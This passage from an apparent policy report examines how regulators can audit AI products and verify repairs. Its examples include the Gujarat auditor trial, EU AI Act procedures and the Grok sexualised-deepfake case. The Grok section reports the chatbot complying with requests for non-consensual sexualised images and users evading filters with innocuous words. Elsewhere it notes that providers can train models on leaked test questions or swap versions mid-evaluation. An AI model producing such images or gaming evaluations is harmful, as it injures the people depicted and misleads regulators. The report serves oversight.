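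Accounts also cover only what a country declares. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while they were checking its declared material. Many countries have since agreed to give inspectors wider access, including environmental sampling that can reveal undeclared work. AI authorities that inspect only registered products can likewise miss unregistered ones.

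### Medical devices: private certifiers and a hidden fraud

In the EU, private certifiers called notified bodies check most higher-risk medical devices before sale and inspect the manufacturers afterwards. The manufacturer chooses and pays its certifier.

From about 2001 the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. Around 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. Employees hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived. French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010, when they inspected the factory after an unusual number of implants had ruptured.

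TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it and that its job was to check the quality system, not the implants. A German patient argued in court that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that it was not using the approved gel. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty under the old rules to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but that they had to act once they had evidence that a device might not comply.

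Regulators could apply the patient's argument to AI by comparing a provider's claims with its bills. If a provider says that its hiring tool runs every CV through a particular licensed model, the bills from the model's developer should show about the same volume of use. A provider that scored one million CVs in March but paid for only 600,000 requests would need to explain the difference. It may have processed several CVs in one request, or used a cheaper model for the rest. Forging these records would be harder than changing a test result, because another company holds copies of them.

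After the scandal, the European Commission recommended in 2013 that certifiers make an unannounced visit to each manufacturer at least once every three years. The binding regulation of 2017 requires only one every five years. Some evidence suggests that surprise matters. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients rated the wards as cleaner during inspection periods. It also cites a study which found that unannounced visits gave better information about care in nursing homes, while announced visits could be better for examining how an organisation works. An AI authority could use both, testing a product without notice and then arranging interviews with the staff.

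Stricter rules for certifiers also reduced certification capacity. In 2023 the EU gave manufacturers of many older devices until 2027 or 2028 to meet the new requirements, partly because there were too few certifiers. Certifiers from the same industry will have to assess medical devices that contain AI.

### The Gujarat trial of pollution auditors

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) used a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat to study two things that scandals cannot show: how often auditors mislead regulators, and whether a reform would stop them.

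The state's pollution regulator was responsible for about 20,000 industrial plants. A 1996 court order required those with high pollution potential to hire outside auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report, but the plants chose and paid them. Plants reported paying 24,000 rupees (about $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost about 40,000 rupees. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

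The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers and the regulator changed it in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Independent engineers returned without warning to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later.
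4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Towards the end of the trial, the engineers also re-checked plants under the old system. Comparing the two sets of readings showed how often auditors had reported a plant as within the legal limit when it was not:

| Measure | Old system | Reformed system |
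|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' soot and dust readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-check readings for soot and dust just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors seem to have picked figures that would pass without looking suspiciously good. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but readings still clustered just below the limit, which suggests some auditors were still inventing them.

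Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution under the new one. The improvement therefore came from the rules and not just from hiring more honest auditors.

The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants with reformed audits than at the others. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, reports a 28% reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants account for much of the average reduction. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the effect fell by almost half, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

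The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The regulator's penalties probably explain why the share hardly changed. The regulator ordered or threatened closure in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. The dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report, made the largest cuts. If a labour or AI regulator never penalises small gaps between men and women, more accurate audits may do little to reduce them.

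Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. Without random assignment of auditors to plants, for example, an auditor could still win business with a reputation for leniency. About 30% of plants in each group filed no audit in a given year, so the reform did not solve the problem of plants failing to submit audits.

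The researchers tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300. They warn that the two-year results may not last if auditors and re-checkers begin to collude.

In 2015 Gujarat introduced software that assigns auditors at random across the state. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since made random assignment a national rule, but left fees to later guidelines. Random assignment does little good if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. The national rules also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the company responsible for the project) among auditors' tasks, which seems inconsistent with random assignment. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a commentary on the legal blog Law and Other Things, warns that unclear authority and poor transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

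In a similar system for hiring tools, providers would pay into a fund, the authority would assign auditors at random, and its own staff would repeat a fifth of the tests. If an auditor falsified one report, the authority would have a 20% chance of re-checking it, and if the auditor falsified five, a 67% chance of re-checking at least one (1 − 0.8⁵). If each audit cost €15,000, auditing 1,000 tools a year would cost €15 million, and the re-checks would add about €3 million.

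New York's law lets companies choose and pay their own auditors, which is the weakness that the Gujarat trial exposed. Nearly all the audits published under the law are favourable. Re-checking a random sample of them, as in the trial, would help to show whether auditors were lenient or companies withheld bad results.

### Who should audit AI companies

Raji and colleagues argue that calling an auditor a "third party" means little if the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, sets the questions and controls publication. They give two examples from hiring software. Pymetrics, which provides hiring tests, helped decide which questions its auditors would ask. HireVue, which sells video-interview software, controlled the scope of its audit and the publicity about the results.

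The same problem occurs in other industries. Car owners who can choose where to have their emissions tested favour lenient testing stations. In a study of nearly 17,000 factory audits, auditors were more lenient towards factories they had inspected before. The evidence on forcing companies to change auditors is more mixed, because a new auditor who is less familiar with the company also knows less about where to look.

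Raji and colleagues therefore want a regulator or accreditation body to choose auditors, or a central fund to pay them. A public board, modelled partly on the one that oversees American accounting firms, would set standards and discipline auditors. They also want a national system for reporting AI incidents, and access for journalists, academics and campaign groups without a company's invitation. These outsiders have found serious faults that official testers missed. The US government's regular tests of facial recognition did not measure differences between ethnic groups until 2019, after outside researchers had published their own audit.

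Each audit should also have a precise legal question. An auditor can test whether an advertising system breaks a particular housing law, but the question "Is there bias?" is too vague to produce a clear finding.

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine American inspection systems, including aviation, nuclear cyber security, medical software and financial auditing, to work out which audits governments should carry out themselves. Public bodies tended to do more of the work where outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risks were uncertain, and checking a company's claims was costly or involved sensitive information. In aviation, officials are heavily involved in designing the checks, collecting the evidence and judging it. For radio devices, private bodies collect and judge the evidence under official supervision.

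By this logic, governments should run the most safety-critical tests of advanced AI models, especially those that require access to the model's internals. Private firms could examine a company's management and security, or run black-box tests, under public supervision. But Stein and colleagues compared only how existing systems divide the work, so their study doesn't show how well each one detects violations. The 737 MAX shows that a regulator can have a large formal role and still know little about the product.

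Brundage and colleagues would rely more on private auditors. They propose that independent for-profit and non-profit bodies examine the companies that build the most capable models, including their security, their decision-making and the AI they use internally. Governments would approve standards and oversee a body that can punish bad auditors. They favor private auditors partly because governments struggle to match private salaries.

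Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance so that readers know how much an audit can establish. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. The second requires more confidential information and covers more of the organisation. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and Brundage and colleagues say that the third and fourth are not yet feasible. An official who reads that a model has "passed an audit" should therefore ask at which level.

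Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for companies' business may approve whatever they see. They suggest that insurers, regulators or an industry levy could fund audits instead, but do not recommend a particular arrangement. Some of the co-authors work at METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI companies' models, so they have a professional interest in the growth of auditing.

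The Gujarat trial suggests that private auditors can report fairly honestly if the company neither chooses nor pays them and someone checks their work. Whether auditors are public or private may therefore matter less than who appoints them. But the authority needs enough expertise to re-check their results, or it will depend on them as the FAA depended on Boeing.

Stronger audits can also make customers less careful. In the model by Burnat and Davidson, independent audits push providers to reduce harm, but customers then spend less on their own monitoring, which cancels part of the gain. An employer might similarly stop comparing how often its hiring tool shortlists men and women once an official auditor has approved it. Authorities should keep requiring employers to monitor their own results.

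### How many people the work needs

In what they call a rough first estimate, Stein and colleagues suggest that a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the United States may need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI, as in nuclear safety and the life sciences. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, days before the office's enforcement powers began. The UK's AI Security Institute, which has no comparable enforcement powers, reports more than 100 technical staff.

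Thirty-six people working 220 days a year provide 7,920 working days. If a thorough evaluation of one model takes eight people six weeks, it uses 240 working days. The unit could then complete 33 evaluations a year if it did nothing else, or about 16 if half its time went on information requests, legal work and learning about new models. If each evaluation took three months, the unit could complete only about eight in that remaining half of its time. Eight evaluations might cover the main releases of two or three leading companies, but would leave little time for the finished AI systems that the Office also supervises.

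Outside experts can add to this capacity, but there aren't many. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people to assess the safety of the most advanced models. In early 2026, METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research had between 15 and 20. Evaluators rarely had more than a few weeks for an assessment, and sometimes had only days, whereas certifying an aircraft takes months or longer. If every leading developer asked for a deep audit at once, there would not be enough auditors.

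Inspecting a hiring tool requires less rare skills. Statisticians and labour inspectors can run paired tests and read logs without knowing how to analyse the inside of a large language model. National authorities could train them faster than the AI Office can recruit specialists, and if providers paid for inspections centrally, the work would depend less on each year's public budget. Nuclear regulators already fund inspectors this way.

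### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A textile mill changes little from week to week, but a provider can update a hiring tool every week. If a serious fault lasts one week, an auditor who tests the tool once a year at a random time has about a 2% chance of testing it during that week. Brundage and colleagues report that companies have also updated a model during an evaluation, or switched to a weaker version when their servers were busy. They recommend that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold, and that the findings lapse when those conditions change.

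Aviation has a slower version of the same problem. MCAS was new software in an aircraft design from the 1960s, and the inspector general found that the FAA's guidance did not adequately cover new technology in existing models. Periodic inspection is still useful for AI companies' staff, procedures and record-keeping, which change more slowly than their software. For the product, an authority needs notice of each important change and a short automatic test after it. The Gujarat method needs a similar adjustment, because the tool may change in the ten days before an engineer repeats a test. The auditor should have the provider preserve the version that was tested.

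Pollution also has agreed measures. Gujarat's limit for soot and dust was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and auditors and re-checkers used the same equipment and procedure. By contrast, two honest auditors of a hiring tool might compare different groups, choose different CVs or disagree about which applicants are equally qualified. Even if they agree on all this, the gaps they measure between men's and women's pass rates can differ by chance. If each tests the tool with 200 men's and 200 women's CVs and about half of the applicants pass, the difference between the two gaps has a standard deviation of about seven percentage points, so a bonus for matching the re-check would mostly reward luck.

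An authority can reduce this problem by prescribing the measure and having the re-checker resubmit the CVs the auditor used, along with some new ones. Large differences in the results for the repeated CVs would suggest an unstable tool, a changed version or a false report. For general-purpose models, organisations still disagree about what counts as a dangerous capability, so paying auditors for accuracy would be premature. Authorities could adopt random assignment and payment from a central fund now, because neither depends on an agreed measure.

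Nuclear accounting works because removing plutonium from a plant reduces the amount left there. Someone who copies an AI model leaves the original in place, so an inventory of models would show nothing missing. The method could still work for the physical chips that run AI, or for records of computing time, as with the hiring tool's bills. Copying also gives AI regulators an advantage over nuclear inspectors. With lawful access to a copy, they can run thousands of tests without interrupting the provider's business, although they still have to confirm that customers receive the same version.

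Airlines also have a commercial reason to share data that might prevent a crash, because they can't hide one and passengers may avoid an airline or aircraft they consider unsafe. But when a hiring tool wrongly rejects a qualified woman, the employer fills the job anyway and may never notice, and the provider keeps its customer. Voluntary sharing is likely to produce much less information in that market, so the law will need to require that authorities receive selection rates and notices of model changes. Protected reporting by individuals should transfer better from aviation to AI. An engineer may see rejected women's scores that are hidden from both the employer and the applicants but, like the Boeing employee in 2016, may tell only a manager unless there is a safe way to tell the regulator.

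## Establishing a violation and checking the repair

A suspicious test result, a complaint or an engineer's tip gives an authority a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove a violation. The provider may be able to show that the official used the wrong settings or that an employer caused the fault. After proving a violation, the authority has to check whether the provider has fixed the product.

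### From a suspicious result to a finding

Suppose an official submits 470 pairs of CVs to a hiring tool. The two CVs in each pair are identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's. The tool approves only the man in 47 pairs and only the woman in 24. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time.

The official should preserve the evidence immediately, because the provider may update the tool overnight. The record should include the time, settings, version number, account and country, along with each pair's exact text and full output. It should also include the pairs that showed no difference, since a file containing only the 47 worst results would mislead a court. The official can then compute a hash of the whole record and deposit the hash with someone outside the team, so that nobody can later claim officials edited the results. The provider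 should receive an order to keep its logs and the tested version.

Next, a colleague who has only the written instructions repeats the test from another account on another day, using some of the original pairs and some new ones. If the gap appears only in the original pairs, it may come from something unusual about those CVs. If it appears in neither set, the provider may have changed the tool, and the tool's version history should show when.

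The official also has to rule out innocent causes:

| Possible cause | How to check |
|---|---|
| A mistake in the test, such as a formatting error in the women's CVs | Swap the names and submit the CVs again |
| One employer's settings | Repeat the test through another employer's account |
| A temporary fault | Compare the time of the test with the provider's error logs |
| A change in a model licensed from another company | Compare the results with the dates of model updates |

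Some of these causes explain a violation without excusing it. If a licensed model changed, the hiring tool's provider is still responsible for its own product, but the authority may want a different repair and a smaller fine.

The official then has to connect the behaviour to a legal duty. The paired test supports an allegation of direct sex discrimination under equality law, but it does not by itself support an allegation of false documentation under the AI Act. For each allegation, the authority should write down the rule, the fact that would show a breach and the evidence for that fact.

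The provider should see the allegation before the authority decides, because the provider may know something that no outsider could. For example, the official's trial account may have used a demonstration version with made-up scores.

### Procedures for AI systems

Under Article 79 of the AI Act (text from ai-act-law.eu), an authority with "sufficient reason" to think that an AI system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it against all the Act's requirements. If fundamental rights are at risk, the authority must also involve the national bodies that protect them, such as an equality body.

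If the system breaks the rules, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days, or sooner if other EU product law requires it. The 2019 market surveillance regulation gives the company at least ten working days to comment before such an order, unless the matter is too urgent. If the company doesn't correct the fault in time, the authority must restrict or ban the system in its own country and send the Commission and other member states its evidence and the company's arguments. Other member states have three months to object, or 30 days if the system breaks one of the Act's bans.

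A provider may be able to switch off emotion recognition within fifteen working days. Retraining a biased hiring tool and testing it properly could take longer, so the provider might have to withdraw the tool in the meantime.

Article 80 deals with providers that wrongly declare their systems not high-risk. The authority evaluates the classification and, if it is wrong, requires the provider to meet the high-risk duties. The provider faces a fine if it fails to do so in time, or if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. Testing the system is not enough to prove that motive. An email in which a manager proposes calling a CV-ranking tool "workflow software" to escape registration would be strong evidence. A reasoned legal opinion written before the launch would suggest an honest mistake.

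Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. For example, a hiring tool might pass every required test for sex and age bias but rank people low if their CVs mention a long illness. After consulting the bodies that protect fundamental rights, the authority can require the company to remove the danger, and the Commission then reviews whether the measure is justified. Providers could reasonably complain that compliance no longer guarantees them access to the market, but nobody can write a technical standard that covers every kind of harm. The authority can't fine the company, because it has committed no violation.

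Missing paperwork has a separate procedure. *Section 3*, a guide to the Act's enforcement articles, lists it as "formal non-compliance" under Article 83. An authority can use this procedure without showing that the product has harmed or endangered anyone.

### Proceedings against model providers

For general-purpose models, the European Commission follows its implementing regulation of July 2026. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, even before it opens formal proceedings. To order them, it needs only a "prima facie" finding, meaning that the evidence points to a violation at first sight.

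Before the Commission can fine a provider, it must send the provider preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence, and the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. A provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline.

The provider can see the Commission's file only after it receives the preliminary findings. It then gets every document mentioned in the findings, with other companies' secrets removed, but not the Commission's internal correspondence. Three weeks is a short time for an engineering team to repeat thousands of tests, especially if the Commission made the provider turn off logging during the Commission's evaluation. To defend itself properly, the provider would need the exact questions and answers from that evaluation.

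A provider that receives the questions could train its model to answer them well, which would make later tests less reliable. The regulation allows companies to use documents from the file only for the case and related court proceedings, but a breach would be hard to detect. The Commission should therefore keep some questions unused until it checks the repair.

The Commission has five years from the end of a violation to impose a fine. Each request for information or other investigative step restarts the five years, up to a total of ten, not counting time in court. The Commission can reopen a closed case if the provider breaks its commitments, the remedy doesn't work, or the decision rested on incomplete or misleading information.

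### How Grok's sexualised images came to light

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, which has since renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence. X, the social network owned by the same group, offers Grok to its users. The most detailed official account, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), describes three ways to reach Grok: a chat window inside X, an @Grok account that replies to public posts, and a separate app and website.

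On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. Users were soon making sexualised images of real women and children. The companies said they learned of this on 28 December, when the @Grok account apologised for an image of two girls who appeared to be 12 to 16 years old.

Journalists and researchers could see the problem because @Grok's replies were public. AI Forensics, a nonprofit, analysed more than 20,000 images from the last week of December and found that over half showed people in minimal clothing and about 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including more than 23,000 of children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, gives three million as a minimum,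 but it is an estimate, and other reports put the total at 1.8 million.

Use of the separate app was much harder to measure. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that it had no reliable way to count the harmful images made there. The commissioner took no position on the total, but he concluded that the images existed, since the public evidence was strong and the companies did not deny it.

The Commission had already sent X questions about Grok on 19 September 2025, partly about antisemitic posts, according to IT-Online. In early January 2026 it ordered X to preserve data, including internal documents about Grok, until the end of the year, as Creatives Unite reported in *EU Orders X to Preserve Data Amid Sexualised Deepfakes Furore*. The Commission will need to extend the order if the case continues into 2027.

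### What repeat tests found after the restrictions

On 9 January, X limited image generation and editing on its platform to paying subscribers. Subscribers are in theory easier to identify, but Henry Ajder, a deepfake expert, told Fortune (2026) that people can give false details and use temporary payment methods. The separate Grok website still offered similar functions.

In mid-January, X announced that it had stopped the @Grok account from making such images. It also promised further restrictions in places where the content is illegal, without naming them. Ofcom (2026), the British regulator, welcomed the first change but kept its investigation open.

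Nine reporters then tested the claim, according to Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). They uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and each other, told Grok that the person had not consented, and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* gives the results:

| Dates | Requests | Sexualised images | Share |
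|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

The fall from 82% to 67% doesn't show that Grok had improved. A difference that large would occur by chance about one time in ten, even if the two sets of requests were equally difficult. Grok described only seven requests as inappropriate. The other failures included error messages and pictures of different people, so some of them may not have been caused by a safeguard.

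The companies told the Canadian commissioner that "adversarial users" had got around the safeguards with innocent-looking words such as "paint" and "floss". That may explain some of the December images, but the reporters made their requests in plain language and said that the person had not agreed. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests, which suggests better safeguards were technically possible.

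The test had limits as legal evidence. The people in the photographs had really agreed to take part, so the results show that a safeguard failed but do not identify new victims. The reporters also did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts. Some American laws cover only images of that kind, so applying them would require different evidence.

Other measurements depended on where researchers looked. AI Forensics found that the share of sampled images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen to nearly 10% by 13 and 14 January. But *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reported a think tank's mid-January analysis in which most user-generated content showed nudity or sexual activity. The two samples probably came from different parts of the service. The reporters likewise found that the public account had improved while the chatbot still complied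 with requests.

In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Their presence doesn't show when someone made them. A company has to remove old images as well as prevent new ones, and a test of new requests checks only whether it prevents new ones.

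### Which laws regulators used

The AI Act played no part in the first investigations. Its ban on systems that make intimate images without consent took effect only on 2 December 2026, so each regulator used another law and had to prove something different:

| Authority | Law | What it is trying to establish | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok | Open since 26 January, no decision |
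| Ofcom | Online Safety Act | Whether X met its duties on illegal content | Open since 12 January, no findings |
| UK Information Commissioner | Data protection law | Whether X and xAI used personal data lawfully and with proper safeguards | Opened on 3 February |
| Privacy Commissioner of Canada | Federal privacy law | Whether the companies had valid consent and an appropriate purpose | Violation found on 11 June, not resolved |
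| Virginia and Oregon | State consumer protection laws | In Virginia's case, whether the companies misrepresented their safeguards | Lawsuits filed on 23 November |

The Commission's case depends heavily on documents. In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission asks whether X sent it a special risk report before adding Grok's functions. Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act set out the general duties to assess and reduce risks (Bellissens, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, 2026). Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that the reports should have covered Grok because it is either part of X or a related system, though X could claim that it is a separate service.

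Ofcom (2026) explained in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok app, because the Online Safety Act generally doesn't cover images that a chatbot makes for one user without searching the internet. It could pursue the same image if someone posted it on X. Ofcom staff tested X and the version of Grok inside X in February and March, in what Digital Policy Alert calls a behavioural audit.

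By October, Ofcom had also found that accounts without an age check could sometimes see pornography on X. X changed its system immediately, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), and the regulator set aside that part of the case to concentrate on illegal content, without deciding whether X had broken the law.

Canada's privacy commissioner reached a conclusion in five months. The companies argued that users were responsible for the images they requested. The commissioner rejected this because the companies had built the image tool, offered it commercially and collected the photographs it altered. According to Mondaq, xAI finished its privacy assessment of the tool only in March 2026, eight months after launch. But the commissioner can't fine the companies or order them to comply, and the commissioner's office has asked for both powers. Ofcom can fine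 X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, so X has more reason to contest every step and Ofcom has more reason to be thorough.

Virginia's lawsuit treats the announcement of the repair as a possible violation in itself. The state alleges that X's statements in January were false or misleading because people could still make the images through the app and website, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images made with AI* (2026). Tests dated that month are therefore valuable evidence. The state also quotes Grok's published instructions, which told it to "assume good intent". It is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation and will have to prove how many there were, which the Canadian commissioner did not have to do.

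The company says that such images have no place on its services and that it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics. It has sued at least three users. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans in the first weeks of the scandal.

### How to verify a repair

An official should first repeat the requests that exposed the violation, then try new ones with the same purpose. Suppose a chatbot complied with 80% of both kinds before the repair. If it now complies with 2% of the old requests and 40% of the new ones, the provider has probably blocked particular phrases and left much of the fault in place. The official should also send some harmless requests. If the chatbot refuses those too, or returns errors, the apparent improvement may come from an outage or a feature that the provider has temporarily switched off.

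The test has to cover every route to the product. For Grok, that means three routes, free and paying accounts, and several countries, since X said that some restrictions would apply only where the images are illegal. With three routes, two kinds of account and five countries, there are 30 combinations. If the official makes only ten requests in each, a combination that still fails 20% of the time has an 11% chance of passing all ten:

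0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

Twenty requests in each combination, or 600 in total, lower that chance to about 1%. This is enough to find a route that the provider forgot. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% on every route would take about 300 requests without a failure in each combination, or 9,000 in total. An authority could start with the smaller test and use the larger one for the most popular routes.

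Some test accounts should have no visible connection to the authority, because the provider could otherwise repair the product only for officials. Ofcom planned to use such accounts where necessary in its compliance research from summer 2026.

Testers must also obey the law. In the United Kingdom, possessing sexual images of children is a crime even if AI made them, and since February it has been a crime to create or request intimate images of adults without their consent. Officials can test with photographs of adults who agree to take part, as the reporters did. To check protections for children, they need special legal authority or have to rely on the provider's records and reports from child protection hotlines.

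Later updates can undo a repair. xAI replaced Grok's image model in December 2024 and again in July 2025, then added the editing button that preceded the scandal. An authority should therefore repeat a short test after each change to the model, the filters or the buttons, and at random times in between. If the fault returns, the provider has less excuse, because it already knew about the danger from the first repair.

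After a proven violation, the company should have to show that its repair works. The Canadian commissioner took this approach with X and xAI. He accepted that they had added several layers of safeguards, but kept the case unresolved because they had not shown that the safeguards worked.

### How much proof each step needs

A false accusation can drive away a company's customers and deprive people of a useful product. It also makes the authority's next accusation less credible. If the authority misses a violation, the harm continues, and competitors learn that they can get away with the same conduct.

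A simple calculation shows why the standard of proof should rise with the severity of the measure. Let *p* be the probability that the product breaks the rules, *F* the cost of acting against a compliant product, and *M* the cost of failing to act against a non-compliant one. Acting is worthwhile if

p > F ÷ (F + M)

Suppose a needless inquiry into a hiring tool costs €50,000 and ignoring a real violation costs €1 million. An inquiry is then justified if the probability of a violation is at least about 5%. If a mistaken ban costs €9 million, the authority should be at least 90% sure of a violation before it bans the tool.

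In the earlier screening example, about 30% of flagged tools were violators, so a flag justifies an inquiry but not a ban. Suppose the official then runs a test that 80% of violators fail, along with 5% of compliant tools. A flagged tool that fails has an 87% probability of being a violator, still slightly too low for a ban. If it also fails a second, independent test of the same quality, the probability rises to 99%. Sending the same CVs again would not count as an independent test, because a mistake in them would affect both results.

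An authority needs less certainty to act when waiting is very harmful. If inaction would cost €36 million and a mistaken restriction €9 million, a 20% probability of a violation is enough to justify the restriction. Nobody can put a reliable price on thousands of sexualised images of children, but the example shows why an authority might act early on incomplete evidence. It can also reduce the harm from a mistake by choosing a narrower measure, such as suspending the editing of real people's photographs while the rest of the chatbot stays available.

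The legal thresholds follow roughly this pattern, although courts don't express them as percentages. An authority needs "sufficient reason" to evaluate a system under Article 79, and the Commission needs a prima facie finding for interim measures against a model. Ofcom needs reasonable grounds to believe a company has broken its duties before issuing a provisional notice. Ofcom says the law sets a "high bar" for asking a court to block a website, partly because blocking restricts freedom of expression.

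Vergnolle sees the Grok case as a test of whether the EU can enforce its rules at all, because child abuse material is plainly illegal. Ofcom, facing similar impatience, says a fair process makes decisions more likely to survive a challenge. Interim measures can partly reconcile speed and fairness, since they stop the harm while the authority completes its evidence. But a company may contest even a final decision for years. In December 2025, after a two-year investigation, the Commission fined X €120 million in a separate case over issues including misleading blue checkmarks. In July 2026, it accepted X's plan to fix violations of the Digital Services Act (BSS, *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations*, 2026). Cook and Chan reported in September that X has nevertheless asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine, with support from the US government (*EU vows to defend its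 stand against X*, 2026).
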